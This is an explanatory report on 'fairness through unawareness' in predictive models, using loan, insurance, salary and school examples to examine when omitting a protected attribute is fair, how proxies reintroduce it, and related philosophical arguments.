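# Fairness through unawareness: when ignoring a protected attribute is fair and when it leaves the person worse off

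## What it means to leave a protected attribute out of a prediction

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a statistical model's predictions about people are fair if the model does not take a protected attribute as an input. A protected attribute is a trait on which law or morality restricts unfavourable treatment, such as ethnicity, sex or disability. Banks, employers, courts and schools all use such predictions. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, describes leaving out the attribute as the first idea that comes to mind for making predictions fair, then explains why most researchers consider it insufficient.

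### The parts of a predictive decision

A bank considering a loan application knows the applicant's income, existing debts and repayment record. These are the features, X. The bank may also know the applicant's ethnicity, the protected attribute A. It wants to know whether the applicant will repay. This is the outcome Y, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The bank already knows Y for past borrowers and uses their records to train a model, which means choosing the formula that best fits what happened.

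Logistic regression is a common choice of formula. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). If ethnicity is among the inputs, it has its own coefficient. Leaving it out means deleting that term and refitting the other coefficients.

The model outputs a predicted probability, R, say 0.85 for this applicant. The bank sets a cut-off, t, and lends whenever R is at least t. The decision, Ŷ, is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. This applicant gets the loan at a cut-off of 0.8 but not at 0.9. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that moving the cut-off trades one kind of mistake for another. With a higher cut-off, the bank turns away more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid.

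The outcome on file is only what somebody recorded. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where a 0 means that the police never caught the person, who may still have broken the law. Loan records are more reliable but also incomplete, because a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to.

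### The rule stated exactly

A blind model computes a prediction R = f(X) from a person's other features X, while an aware model also uses the protected attribute A, so that R = f(X, A). Under Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness through unawareness, an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes in making the decision, so any function of X alone qualifies. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) writes the same condition as c(x, 0) = c(x, 1) for every x, where c is the decision rule and 0 and 1 are the two groups. Two loan applicants with the same income, debts and repayment record get the same decision whatever their ethnicity.

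*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) extends the rule to cover both the score and the threshold applied to it. A bank that computes a score without using ethnicity, but then lends to one ethnic group at 0.80 and to another at 0.75, still uses ethnicity in its decision. Hardt and colleagues propose such group-specific thresholds as a way to make an existing score fairer by their own standard.

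The rule concerns inputs and nothing else. A bank that tossed a coin for every applicant would satisfy it. So the rule by itself carries no promise about accuracy, and what a blind model loses depends on the facts. With plenty of data, the best a blind model can do is to estimate

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) · P(A = a | X = x).

The blind estimate is an average of the groups' repayment rates, weighted by each group's share of the people who have features x. If applicants with the same features repay equally often in every group, the blind estimate equals each group's actual rate. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) assume the same condition, that group membership adds no information once the features are known. They note that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because detailed enough features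 can reveal a person's group. If the groups' rates differ at the same x, the blind estimate is too high for one group and too low for another.

### Collecting, training and using

A protected attribute can be left out at different stages, and writers often don't distinguish between them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes unawareness within a few lines as keeping the attribute out of decisions, out of training and out of the data. A University of Edinburgh lesson by Michael Rovatsos describes it as ignoring the attribute in training and "maybe not even collecting it". *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) separates the steps of measurement, model learning and action. It helps to follow these steps and to imagine three banks.

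One bank never asks applicants about their ethnicity. Its model therefore makes predictions without that information, but the bank also cannot find out whether it refuses one group more often than others.

Another bank asks applicants for the protected attribute, keeps the answers in a separate file and trains its model on the other features alone. Its model may be identical to the one at the bank that never asks, but this bank can later use the file to compare how the groups fared. Hardt and colleagues assume that the protected attribute A is recorded alongside the features X and the outcome Y, even for testing a predictor built only on X.

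The remaining bank uses the ethnicity of past borrowers during training. It might, for example, reject any set of coefficients under which approval rates differ too much between groups. The finished formula uses only income, debts and repayment record, so a new applicant never has to state an ethnicity. According to Kilbertus, training a model to meet a fairness criterion typically requires the sensitive data, and his thesis develops cryptographic methods that keep those data encrypted during training.

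All three banks run blind models under the usual definition, which concerns inputs. The definition in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* also bars the attribute from influencing training, so the bank that trained with ethnicity does not meet it. An official who orders a bank to "remove ethnicity" could mean any of these three arrangements, but only the bank that never asks about ethnicity cannot check its own results by ethnicity.

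### From blind treatment to a formal definition

The idea of leaving out a protected attribute is older than machine learning. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, trace it to the ideal of being "blind" to a trait to counter discrimination. They cite research that documented discriminatory practices under race-blind approaches in education, housing, credit and criminal justice, and a line of work that found race-blind policy less efficient in the long run than race-conscious policy. They also cite studies that found blindness works for some specific tasks.

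In computer science the starting point is a paper that opposes the idea. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call it "fairness through blindness". Their title is easy to misread as a plea for looking at ethnicity or sex. The awareness they have in mind is knowledge of how similar two people are for the task at hand, expressed as a distance d(x, y) between person x and person y. They then require

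D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M(x) is the set of chances that x has of each possible decision, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. Two applicants who are nearly alike in creditworthiness must have nearly the same chance of a loan. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links this to Aristotle's notion of justice as consistency. The hard part is the distance itself, which somebody has to choose and defend.

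Judging how similar people are can require knowledge of their group. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a group that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An organisation that wants talent but knows nothing of the group's culture recruits from economics. It may hire equal shares from both populations and still pick the wrong members of the group. Dwork and colleagues write that the errors "come from *ignoring* membership" in the group. They also warn that other data can reveal a trait the model does not receive.

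Hardt and colleagues' October 2016 paper uses the phrase "fairness through unawareness" in quotation marks and calls the approach naïve. Kusner and colleagues associate the approach with another paper from that year, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues' *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, but the fit is loose. That paper defines "process fairness" as the share of people who think it fair to use every one of a model's features. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 American online workers about nine features for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Only 21% thought it fair to use race, rising to 42% if race made the prediction more accurate, while 95% thought it fair to use the number of prior offences. A model that ignores protected attributes can still score badly on this measure if it uses a defendant's juvenile record, which many people think unfair to use. The models that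 scored above 0.9 on process fairness all left out race, gender and age, and they reached at most 64.5% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for the most accurate model.

Kusner and colleagues formally defined fairness through unawareness in 2017 as a baseline for their own proposal, counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. Gajane and Pechenizkiy define unawareness in almost the same words in their survey. Most opinion since then has been against the rule. Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, call it obsolete because large datasets now contain so many correlated features. The best recent defence is limited. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, grant that unawareness does not guarantee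 fairness, but show that models without the attribute can be nearly as accurate as models that use it while narrowing the gap between groups. They think anyone who wants to include the attribute should have to justify doing so.

### Criteria that concern results

Most other definitions of fairness apply to what the model produces, whatever went into it. Statistical parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

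P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equalized odds holds when true positive rates and false positive rates are the same in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Calibration within groups holds when, among people with a predicted probability v, a share v have the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = v, A = a) = v, for every v and every a.

At the bank, parity means that both groups have the same approval rate. Equalized odds means that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and that applicants who would default also have the same chance in both groups. Calibration means that, in each group, 85 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.85 repay.

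A bank can meet demographic parity by approving the best applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. Hardt and colleagues note that a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but such a predictor violates demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates.

Calibrated models can make very different decisions about the same people, even before groups are considered. Höltgen and Oliver imagine four equally common types of people whose true probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7, with a cut-off of 0.5 for approval. A model that gives the first three types their average of 0.45 is perfectly calibrated and approves only the last type. A model that gives everyone the overall average of 0.5125 is also calibrated, but it approves everybody.

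All three criteria depend only on how A, Y and the model's output are related, so checking them requires data on A. Checking unawareness requires only the list of inputs. A model that satisfies unawareness may not satisfy the three criteria, and vice versa. The scoring rules that Kleinberg and colleagues study have no access to group membership, and the paper is largely about how such rules can still be biased between groups.

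American discrimination law makes a parallel distinction. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination or a decision based explicitly on a protected attribute. Disparate impact is a disproportionate effect on a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended it. Unawareness does not rule out disparate impact. People often say it prevents disparate treatment, but sources disagree about when using the attribute counts as disparate treatment. Kilbertus says that a model that differentiates on group membership is, to a first approximation, a case of it, whereas Kizilcec and Lee hold that including the attribute among the inputs is not, unless there is also a case for intent.

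### Reading a causal diagram

The formulas above measure how often things occur together, whatever the reason. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) argues that many fairness questions are fundamentally causal, because people want to know whether and how a trait causes an unjust result. Researchers draw causal claims as diagrams, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

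In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. A has an effect on Y if changing A, as in an experiment, would change Y while everything that does not depend on A stayed the same. In that case, a path of arrows leads from A to Y. A missing arrow from A to Y means that A has no direct effect on Y, which is often a strong assumption.

Effects can pass through something in between. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, describes a transport department that predicts accident rates from driving ability:

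visual impairment → driving ability → prediction.

The model is blind to the impairment because its only input is driving ability, but the impairment still affects the prediction through driving ability. The analyst decides how much detail to include in the causal diagram. Kusner and colleagues start with a single arrow from a protected attribute to loan default, then redraw it with employment between the two to account for prejudiced employers who reject qualified people.

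Two variables can also move together because they share a cause. In an example from the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), a system decides which teachers to fire, and the location of the school affects both the level of a teacher's pupils and the firing decision:

pupils' level ← school location → firing.

Anyone who simply compared firing rates between teachers of weak and strong classes would be measuring the influence of location as well.

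In a prediction about a person, the arrow from the protected attribute A to the outcome Y depends on how the world works, while the arrow from A to the prediction depends partly on whoever builds the model. When a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, it may leave out their ethnicity. Beigang treats this as the standard example of a fair prediction, with no arrow from ethnicity to either repayment or the prediction. When a school predicts which pupils will need support, it may leave out a learning disability that it knows about. In this case there is an arrow from the disability to the need for support, but no direct arrow from the disability to the prediction.

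## When the attribute has no effect on the outcome

Fairness through unawareness looks most clearly right when the protected attribute makes no difference to the outcome. In the bank example, Beigang holds that leaving out ethnicity is fair and "even morally required", because ethnicity has no effect on repayment. He thinks the same is true of most of the striking cases of discrimination, such as predicting reoffending from race or quantitative ability from gender.

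The reasoning behind the bank case fits into two premises and a conclusion:

1. A prediction about a person may count only what bears on the outcome.
2. Ethnicity does not bear on whether a person repays a loan.
3. So a prediction of repayment may not count ethnicity.

The conclusion follows only if "bears on" means the same thing in both premises. The phrase has at least three possible meanings, and whether the premises are true depends on which one we pick.

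### Three meanings of "no effect"

If ethnicity has no correlation with repayment, every group repays at the same rate, so P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = 2), where 1 and 2 are the two groups. A bank that knew only an applicant's ethnicity could predict repayment no better than a bank that knew nothing about the applicant.

Ethnicity might have *no causal effect* on repayment by any route, whether directly or through something in between. This is the meaning Beigang uses. He measures an attribute's relevance for a person with features x as

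P(Y_a = 1 | A = a, X = x) − P(Y_a′ = 1 | A = a, X = x),

where Y_a is the outcome with the attribute and Y_a′ is the outcome the same person would have had without it.

Ethnicity might also add *no further information* once the bank knows the features:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), for every x and every a.

An attribute often correlates with an outcome it doesn't affect. Suppose that one ethnic group happened to settle in a mining region where the mines later closed. Its members may default on loans more often than other people even though ethnicity caused none of the defaults. Whether ethnicity adds information about repayment then depends on whether the bank records where applicants live. An attribute can also affect the outcome but add no information once other facts are known. In Beigang's driving example, a visual impairment raises a person's accident rate by reducing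 driving ability. A transport department that could measure driving ability perfectly would learn nothing more about accident risk from the diagnosis.

### A bank that gains nothing from knowing ethnicity

When ethnicity adds no further information, the blind model averages group rates that are all equal, so its estimate matches the aware model's for every applicant. The aware model's advantage in average squared error is the average of (P(Y = 1 | X, A) − P(Y = 1 | X))², which is zero here. With limited data, the aware model may do slightly worse, because it has to estimate a coefficient for ethnicity whose true value is zero, and the estimate will rarely be exactly zero.

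Suppose repayment depends only on income. People with high incomes repay 90% of the time and people with low incomes 60% of the time, whatever their ethnicity. In group 1, 70% have high incomes, and in group 2, 40% do. The bank lends to anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 70%. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are as follows.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
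| High income (90% repay) | 700 | 400 |
| Low income (60% repay) | 300 | 600 |
| Would repay | 630 + 180 = 810 | 360 + 360 = 720 |
| Average predicted repayment | 81% | 72% |
| Approved at a cut-off of 70% | 70% | 40% |

The blind and aware models give the same predictions for all 2,000 people: a 0.9 probability of repayment for those with a high income and 0.6 for everyone else. The approval rates are 70% in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and removing ethnicity from the model does not narrow the gap. Among people who would have repaid, the bank turns away 180 of 810 in group 1 (22%) and 360 of 720 in group 2 (50%).

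Now suppose the bank knows ethnicity but not income. Its best estimate of the chance of repayment is 81% for everyone in group 1 and 72% for everyone in group 2. With a cut-off of 75%, it would lend to everyone in group 1 and refuse everyone in group 2, including the 400 people who have a 90% chance of repaying. Ethnicity helps predict repayment here only because the bank does not know income.

A blind model can leave people worse off even when the protected attribute has no correlation with the outcome. If group 2 in the example instead repaid 96% of the time on high incomes and 71% on low ones, while group 1 stayed as it was, both groups would repay 81% of the time overall, and ethnicity would have no correlation with repayment. But the blind model pools the two groups, so it would give everyone with a low income a probability of about 67%. It would refuse 600 people in group 2 whom an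 aware model would accept, because their actual chance of repaying is 71%, just above the original cut-off of 70%.

In the original example, nobody in group 2 can complain that the bank misread the evidence, but the gap in approvals may still be bad. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) offers an explanation. If a society has distributed money and opportunity unequally between groups, accurate predictions will be less favourable to the disadvantaged group, and decisions based on those predictions will keep the inequality going. Once a visible trait correlates with success, employers and lenders use it as a shortcut. Members of the group come to expect this and may do less to develop their skills, which strengthens the correlation. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks then concentrate the losses, and stigma makes other people less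 inclined to help.

Eidelson's objection would apply even to a decision-maker who never misjudged a candidate, so a more accurate model would not answer it. He prefers it to an objection from another legal scholar, Deborah Hellman, who argues that it is wrong to take an earlier injustice, or its effects, as a reason for making the victim worse off. Her objection depends on why group 2 has lower incomes. If the reason is employers' prejudice, she thinks a bank that refuses loans because of those incomes compounds the wrong. Eidelson objects instead to the effects the refusals will have on society in the future.

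### Does ethnicity bear on repayment?

In the worked example, income accounts for the whole difference in repayment between the groups. The best American evidence does not show that, but it does show that race correlates with repayment. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black people had a bill or debt at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, compared with 50% of Hispanic, 36% of White and 20% of Asian people.

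Income explains only a small part of this. People who rank one percentile higher in income in their twenties are 0.35 percentage points less likely to fall behind. Black and White people differ by about 16 percentiles, so income accounts for roughly 5.5 points of a 37-point gap. Accounting for unstable incomes and detailed wealth data as well explains at most 33% of the gaps. Similar gaps remain even among people who consistently earn more than $300,000 a year.

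Bakker and colleagues also ran an approximate test of whether race adds further information. American credit scores are not allowed to use race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with the same score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a payment within the next four years, compared with 47% of White and 39% of Asian people. The score therefore understates the risk for Black borrowers and overstates it for Asian borrowers. At this score, a model that also used race would rate Black applicants lower, so leaving race out makes the predictions less accurate but benefits those applicants.

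*Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that 25-year-old Black consumers with spotless repayment records both before and after the score date have average scores more than 30 points below those of comparable White consumers. A model that lowered scores because of race would leave these Black consumers even worse off.

These findings may not fully apply to Beigang's bank. The overdue items were most often phone, television and energy bills, and far fewer were loans. A bank also sees more than a credit score, and ethnicity might be less informative once the bank has considered everything on the application form. Bakker and colleagues cite earlier studies that found more missed mortgage payments among Black borrowers with similar scores, but also work by Blattner and Nelson that found no such bias among mortgage applicants. The company behind the score also reported no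 racial bias, but it had guessed people's race from their ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced its result and found that it was mainly due to that method.

None of this means that ethnicity itself causes missed payments. Parents' credit scores alone account for about a third of the gaps by race, class and hometown. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved at different ages, and estimate that exposure to a place during childhood explains at least 52% of the differences between hometowns and that adult income accounts for at most a tenth of that effect. Their evidence that childhood surroundings also shape the racial gap is only suggestive. The longer children lived in a new town, the more their repayment moved towards that of their own racial group there.

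If a person's ethnicity influences where the family can live, which school the children attend or how employers treat them, then it affects repayment indirectly. Beigang gives this too little attention. In the parallel case of reoffending, he argues that ethnicity is not a cause of crime because differences in crime rates disappear when researchers control for socioeconomic factors. But controlling for poverty removes any effect that runs through poverty, so the finding shows at most that ethnicity has no *direct* effect. In his driving example, he counts an effect that runs entirely through driving ability. By that standard, an effect of ethnicity that runs through discrimination and income should also count, and the bank no longer fits his description.

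The factual premise is therefore plausible only in a narrower form, that ethnicity has no effect on repayment except through a person's circumstances. That may well be true, but ethnicity could still add information, because the bank knows little about applicants' childhoods and only part of their circumstances as adults.

### Signs that are not causes

The other premise was that a prediction may use only factors that bear on the outcome. This premise also depends on whether "bear on" means causing the outcome or merely being a sign of it.

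*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) contrasts two standards of relevance. People who make lending decisions without statistics look for factors that contribute to repayment, such as a job, disposable income and thrift. A statistical model uses anything that correlates with repayment. If people with more than two credit cards have payment difficulties more often, the model lowers their scores, whether or not the extra card contributed to those difficulties. Hinsch accepts the statistical standard even for protected attributes. He thinks gender may count for or against an applicant if it predicts creditworthiness, although it does not cause anyone to repay.

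Beigang would object, since an attribute that influences the prediction without influencing the outcome is his typical case of wrongful discrimination. But a general ban on using signs that are not causes is hard to accept. An applicant's repayment record is mostly a sign, because paying on time last year does little to make someone pay on time next year, and both come from the same habits and circumstances. Under such a ban, a bank would have to ignore this record, which is some of the most useful information it has and which most people think it fair to use.

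Hinsch does require predictions to be right equally often in each group, so that a woman the model rates as a bad risk is as likely to be one as a man with the same rating. This condition can fail when there is little data about successful members of a group. He cites evidence that cognitive ability tests used in hiring often predict women's performance less well than men's. He also thinks the burdens a decision places on people must be proportionate and fit a just distribution overall.

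He points out that leaving out an attribute can hurt the group the omission was meant to protect. Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, does not use gender in its scores. Inconclusive evidence suggests that women may often be the lower credit risk. If so, including gender would improve their ratings. Women also cause fewer traffic accidents on average, but under gender-blind pricing they pay the same for insurance as men.

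Hinsch only partly answers one complaint. He imagines an employer who hesitates to promote an ambitious woman because women leave such careers early more often than men do. She objects that the employer should not judge her by her group. Hinsch replies that the main problem is judging her on too little information, and that the employer should also consider her education and professional record. He admits that even then, being a woman would count against her as long as the statistical difference remained, and that one may still have qualms about this.

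So the original argument faces a dilemma. If only causes may count, the bank can't use its repayment records, but if signs may count too, ethnicity seems to qualify in the American data. A defender could say that protected attributes must be causes while ordinary features can be signs, but they would need a reason to treat ethnicity differently from the number of credit cards. The usual reason is that people have a right to be treated as individuals.

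### Treating people as individuals

Beigang illustrates this idea with a landlord who rejects an applicant because of their religion, assuming that people of that religion don't pay rent reliably. The applicant has shown evidence of a secure job and good references from previous landlords. The landlord has given too much weight to the applicant's religion and too little to the applicant's own conduct.

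Beigang takes his account of this wrong from Eidelson. The first version, *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013), already denied that the requirement to treat people as individuals forbids generalising about them. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (Eidelson 2020) gives a fuller account and distinguishes two meanings of "treating people as individuals". Sometimes the phrase just means deciding case by case. In this sense, a town that tests each dog for aggression treats dogs as individuals, and a town that bans certain breeds doesn't. Case-by-case decisions are often more accurate, but they take more work, and nobody thinks we owe them to dogs out of respect.

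The other sense is about respect for people as autonomous, meaning that they can shape their own lives. A judgement about someone meets this standard under two conditions:

- It gives reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used that autonomy, where such evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
- If it concerns the person's choices, it does not belittle their capacity to choose otherwise.

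Eidelson's examples of failure include an employer who rejects an applicant over an old criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

This gives a reason for treating a repayment record differently from ethnicity, because the record at least partly reflects a person's choices and ethnicity does not. But although the account requires the bank to include the record, it does not require the bank to exclude ethnicity. Eidelson is explicit that respect for individuals never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant facts, and he thinks it can even require attention to race. For example, a graduate school might treat a student's close contact with professors as a sign of initiative. Professors reply more readily to white men who approach them, so the same record of contact shows more initiative in other students. A committee that does not know applicants' race and gender will underrate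 those who are not white men.

Beigang draws a stronger conclusion from the account than Eidelson does. He holds that a protected attribute may influence a prediction only as far as it is relevant, and he defines relevance as causal effect on the outcome. Eidelson's argument concerns relevant evidence, which can include signs of the outcome that don't cause it. The two agree about the landlord, who ignored the job and the references. They disagree about a lender who reads the whole file and also counts ethnicity because it improves the estimate.

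A more radical reply is that nobody can predict anything about a person without generalising from groups. In the worked example, the bank also judges by group when it gives a wealthy applicant a 90% chance of repaying because 90% of high earners repay. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, cites several philosophers who reject the principle on grounds like these, including Michael Levin, who holds that people "must always be judged by the classes to which they belong". Her own example is a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a shop and asks someone in a uniform for help. The child does nothing wrong, although she is judging a stranger by apparent group membership.

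This reply defeats the simple version of the principle, that it is always wrong to judge someone by a group, but not Eidelson's version or that of the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that we treat people as individuals if we use all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. Beeghly objects that this excuses a bigot who grew up in a closed sect and never had access to better information. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen object to Eidelson's version because we can disrespect people's autonomy, for instance by wrongly locking them up, without overlooking their individuality. They think treating people as individuals means noticing that they are agents with their own beliefs, desires and intentions.

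Despite these disagreements, Eidelson, Lippert-Rasmussen, and Munch and Knudsen all give grounds for condemning the bank if it refuses everyone in group 2 without reading the applicants' incomes, which it has on file. Their accounts give no general reason to object if the bank reads the incomes and also knows the applicants' ethnicity. Treating people as individuals therefore mainly requires using more features, and a blind model with few features can fall far short of this.

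The best argument for leaving ethnicity out in Beigang's example is simpler than his own. When ethnicity adds no further information, the bank loses no accuracy by ignoring it, so even a minor objection to using it is reason enough to leave it out. Eidelson describes one such objection, that social conventions can make an act disrespectful even when nothing deeper is wrong with it. Many people would take it as an insult if a bank scored them by ethnicity. If ethnicity does improve the estimates, the bank has to weigh the gain in accuracy against that insult and the effect of its refusals on an already unequal society.

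## How an omitted attribute still shapes the prediction

When knowing ethnicity would improve a bank's estimates, a model that isn't given ethnicity can recover part of that improvement from features that indicate it, such as postcode, school or surname. A feature that can stand in for a protected attribute is called a proxy.

### Guessing the group from the postcode

Suppose a city has two ethnic groups of equal size. For whatever reason, 90% of group 1 repay their loans and 70% of group 2 do. Nine in ten people in the north of the city belong to group 1, and nine in ten in the south belong to group 2. Within each group, people in the north and south repay at the same rate.

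A bank trains a blind model with postcode as its only feature. Among past borrowers in the north, the repayment rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. In the south it is 72%. The model fits these two rates and never computes anyone's ethnicity, but the 16-point difference comes entirely from the different ethnic makeup of the two regions.

This is the weighted average from the start of the report, with each group's share of the postcode as its weight. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, derive the same formula for insurance premiums. They trace proxy discrimination to these weights, because the weights amount to a guess about the customer's group.

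Training for accuracy favours using the postcode to guess ethnicity. Without the postcode, the bank's best prediction would be 80% for everybody, which is 10 percentage points away from each person's group rate. The average squared error relative to those rates would be 0.01. Using the postcode lowers it to 0.0036, achieving 64% of the reduction that using ethnicity itself would.

An aware model would give 90% to everyone in group 1 and 70% to everyone in group 2. The blind model's predictions are 18 points higher for members of group 2 who live in the north and 18 points lower for members of group 1 who live in the south. Most people's predictions differ by only 2 points. At a cut-off of 80%, a bank using the blind model refuses everyone in the south.

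Real models usually combine many features, each of which may reveal little by itself. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how well all the other features together predict the protected attribute in standard research datasets. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For gender, the score was 0.93 in census records used to predict income and 0.998 in chest X-rays. For ethnicity, it was only 0.69 in data on reoffending and 0.68 in data on employment.

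They also showed that blind models use this information. In the census training data, they relabelled some high-earning women as low earners, then tested the models on correct data. Before the change, the models correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap to 21 points, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55, although the models never received gender as an input. Relabelling the minority group in the employment data in the same way widened the gap only from 5 points to 9. The proxies in that data were too weak for the model to separate the groups, so the false labels made it underrate both.

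Text can also reveal a person's group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, took 100 invented résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with different groups in Singapore. Language models identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues attributed the ethnicity guesses mainly to the languages listed, which an employer could easily delete. But Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave 620 Australian résumés an identical language entry, and nine models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. The models always succeeded when the cues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were faint. Both teams wrote the cues themselves, and Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical ones, so ordinary résumés may reveal less.

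### Omitted-variable bias

In a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much of the missing attribute's influence a feature takes over. Suppose the outcome really follows

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂A + e,

where e is noise unrelated to X and A. Now describe the attribute by its own best-fitting line on the feature:

A = c + dX + u.

Here d is the slope of A on X, equal to Cov(X, A)/Var(X), and u is the part of A that X can't predict, which is uncorrelated with X by construction. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

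Y = (b₀ + b₂c) + (b₁ + b₂d)X + (b₂u + e).

The last bracket is uncorrelated with X, so fitting Y on X alone gives X the weight b₁ + b₂d instead of b₁. The extra b₂d is the omitted-variable bias, and collecting more data does not remove it. The bias is zero only if the attribute has no weight of its own (b₂ = 0) or is uncorrelated with the feature (d = 0).

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, works through an example with ten people. Employers in an imaginary society pay a monthly salary of 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, but they pay immigrants 500 less out of prejudice. The five immigrants have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 years of education, and the five natives have 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The slope of immigrant status on education is about −0.056, so the bias is −500 × −0.056 = 28. A blind model fitted to these salaries gives

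salary = 602 + 128 × education.

Žliobaitė's remedy is to fit the model with ethnicity included, then replace the ethnicity term with the same constant for everyone. Using the average penalty of 250 as the constant gives 750 + 100 × education.

| | Actual salary | Blind model | Žliobaitė's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant, 1 year of education | 600 | 730 | 850 |
| Native, 1 year | 1,100 | 730 | 850 |
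| Immigrant, 10 years | 1,500 | 1,882 | 1,750 |
| Native, 10 years | 2,000 | 1,882 | 1,750 |

Who loses under the blind model depends on what it is compared with. Compared with actual salaries, every immigrant gains and every native loses. Compared with the remedy, people with less than the average 5.3 years of education lose and the rest gain. Four of the five immigrants are below that average, but only one of the five natives is. That native has one year of education and is underpaid because their schooling is typical of an immigrant.

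Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the attribute is "likely to amplify discrimination". In this example, that is true only compared with the remedy. The average gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in actual salaries, 333 under the blind model and 260 under the remedy. The blind model removes most of the effect of prejudice and attributes some of the rest to education.

Lindholm and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for insurance, a "discrimination-free price" that averages the aware model's predictions using the same group weights for every customer. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that this price equals the blind price when the attribute adds no information beyond the features.

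### Disparities that were not in the outcomes

In the salary example, the prejudice was already in the data. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, show that a blind model can also create a disparity of its own. They measure the gap between two groups' average outcomes, measure the same gap in the predictions, and subtract:

introduced total variation = |E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| − |E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0)|.

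Here Ŷ is the model's output, which may be a probability or a decision. A positive result means that the predictions differ more between the groups than the outcomes do.

One of their examples is a music course. The model predicts whether a student will pass the final test (Y) from the result of an initial test (T). Musical aptitude (M) affects both tests, but gender (A) affects only the initial one:

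A → T ← M → Y, with T → Ŷ.

Half the students of each gender are talented. Among talented students, all the men pass the initial test, but only 90% of the women do. Among untalented students, 5% of each gender pass it. In the final test, 95% of talented students and 5% of untalented students pass, whatever their gender, so half of the men and half of the women pass.

Gender reveals nothing about aptitude until we know the initial result. A man who failed the initial test is certainly untalented, while a woman who failed might be one of the talented 10%. The blind model can't make this distinction. Working through the probabilities gives these predicted chances of passing the final test:

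| | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Woman who failed it | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Man who passed it | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Man who failed it | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Average for women | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average for men | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The blind model introduces a gap of about 4 percentage points, and adding gender removes it. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the model is as accurate as its inputs allow and is trained with a loss, such as squared error, that is minimised by predicting the expected outcome. An aware model then predicts E(Y | X, A) for each person. The average of those predictions within a group is E(Y | A), the group's actual average, so the model adds nothing to the actual gap between groups.

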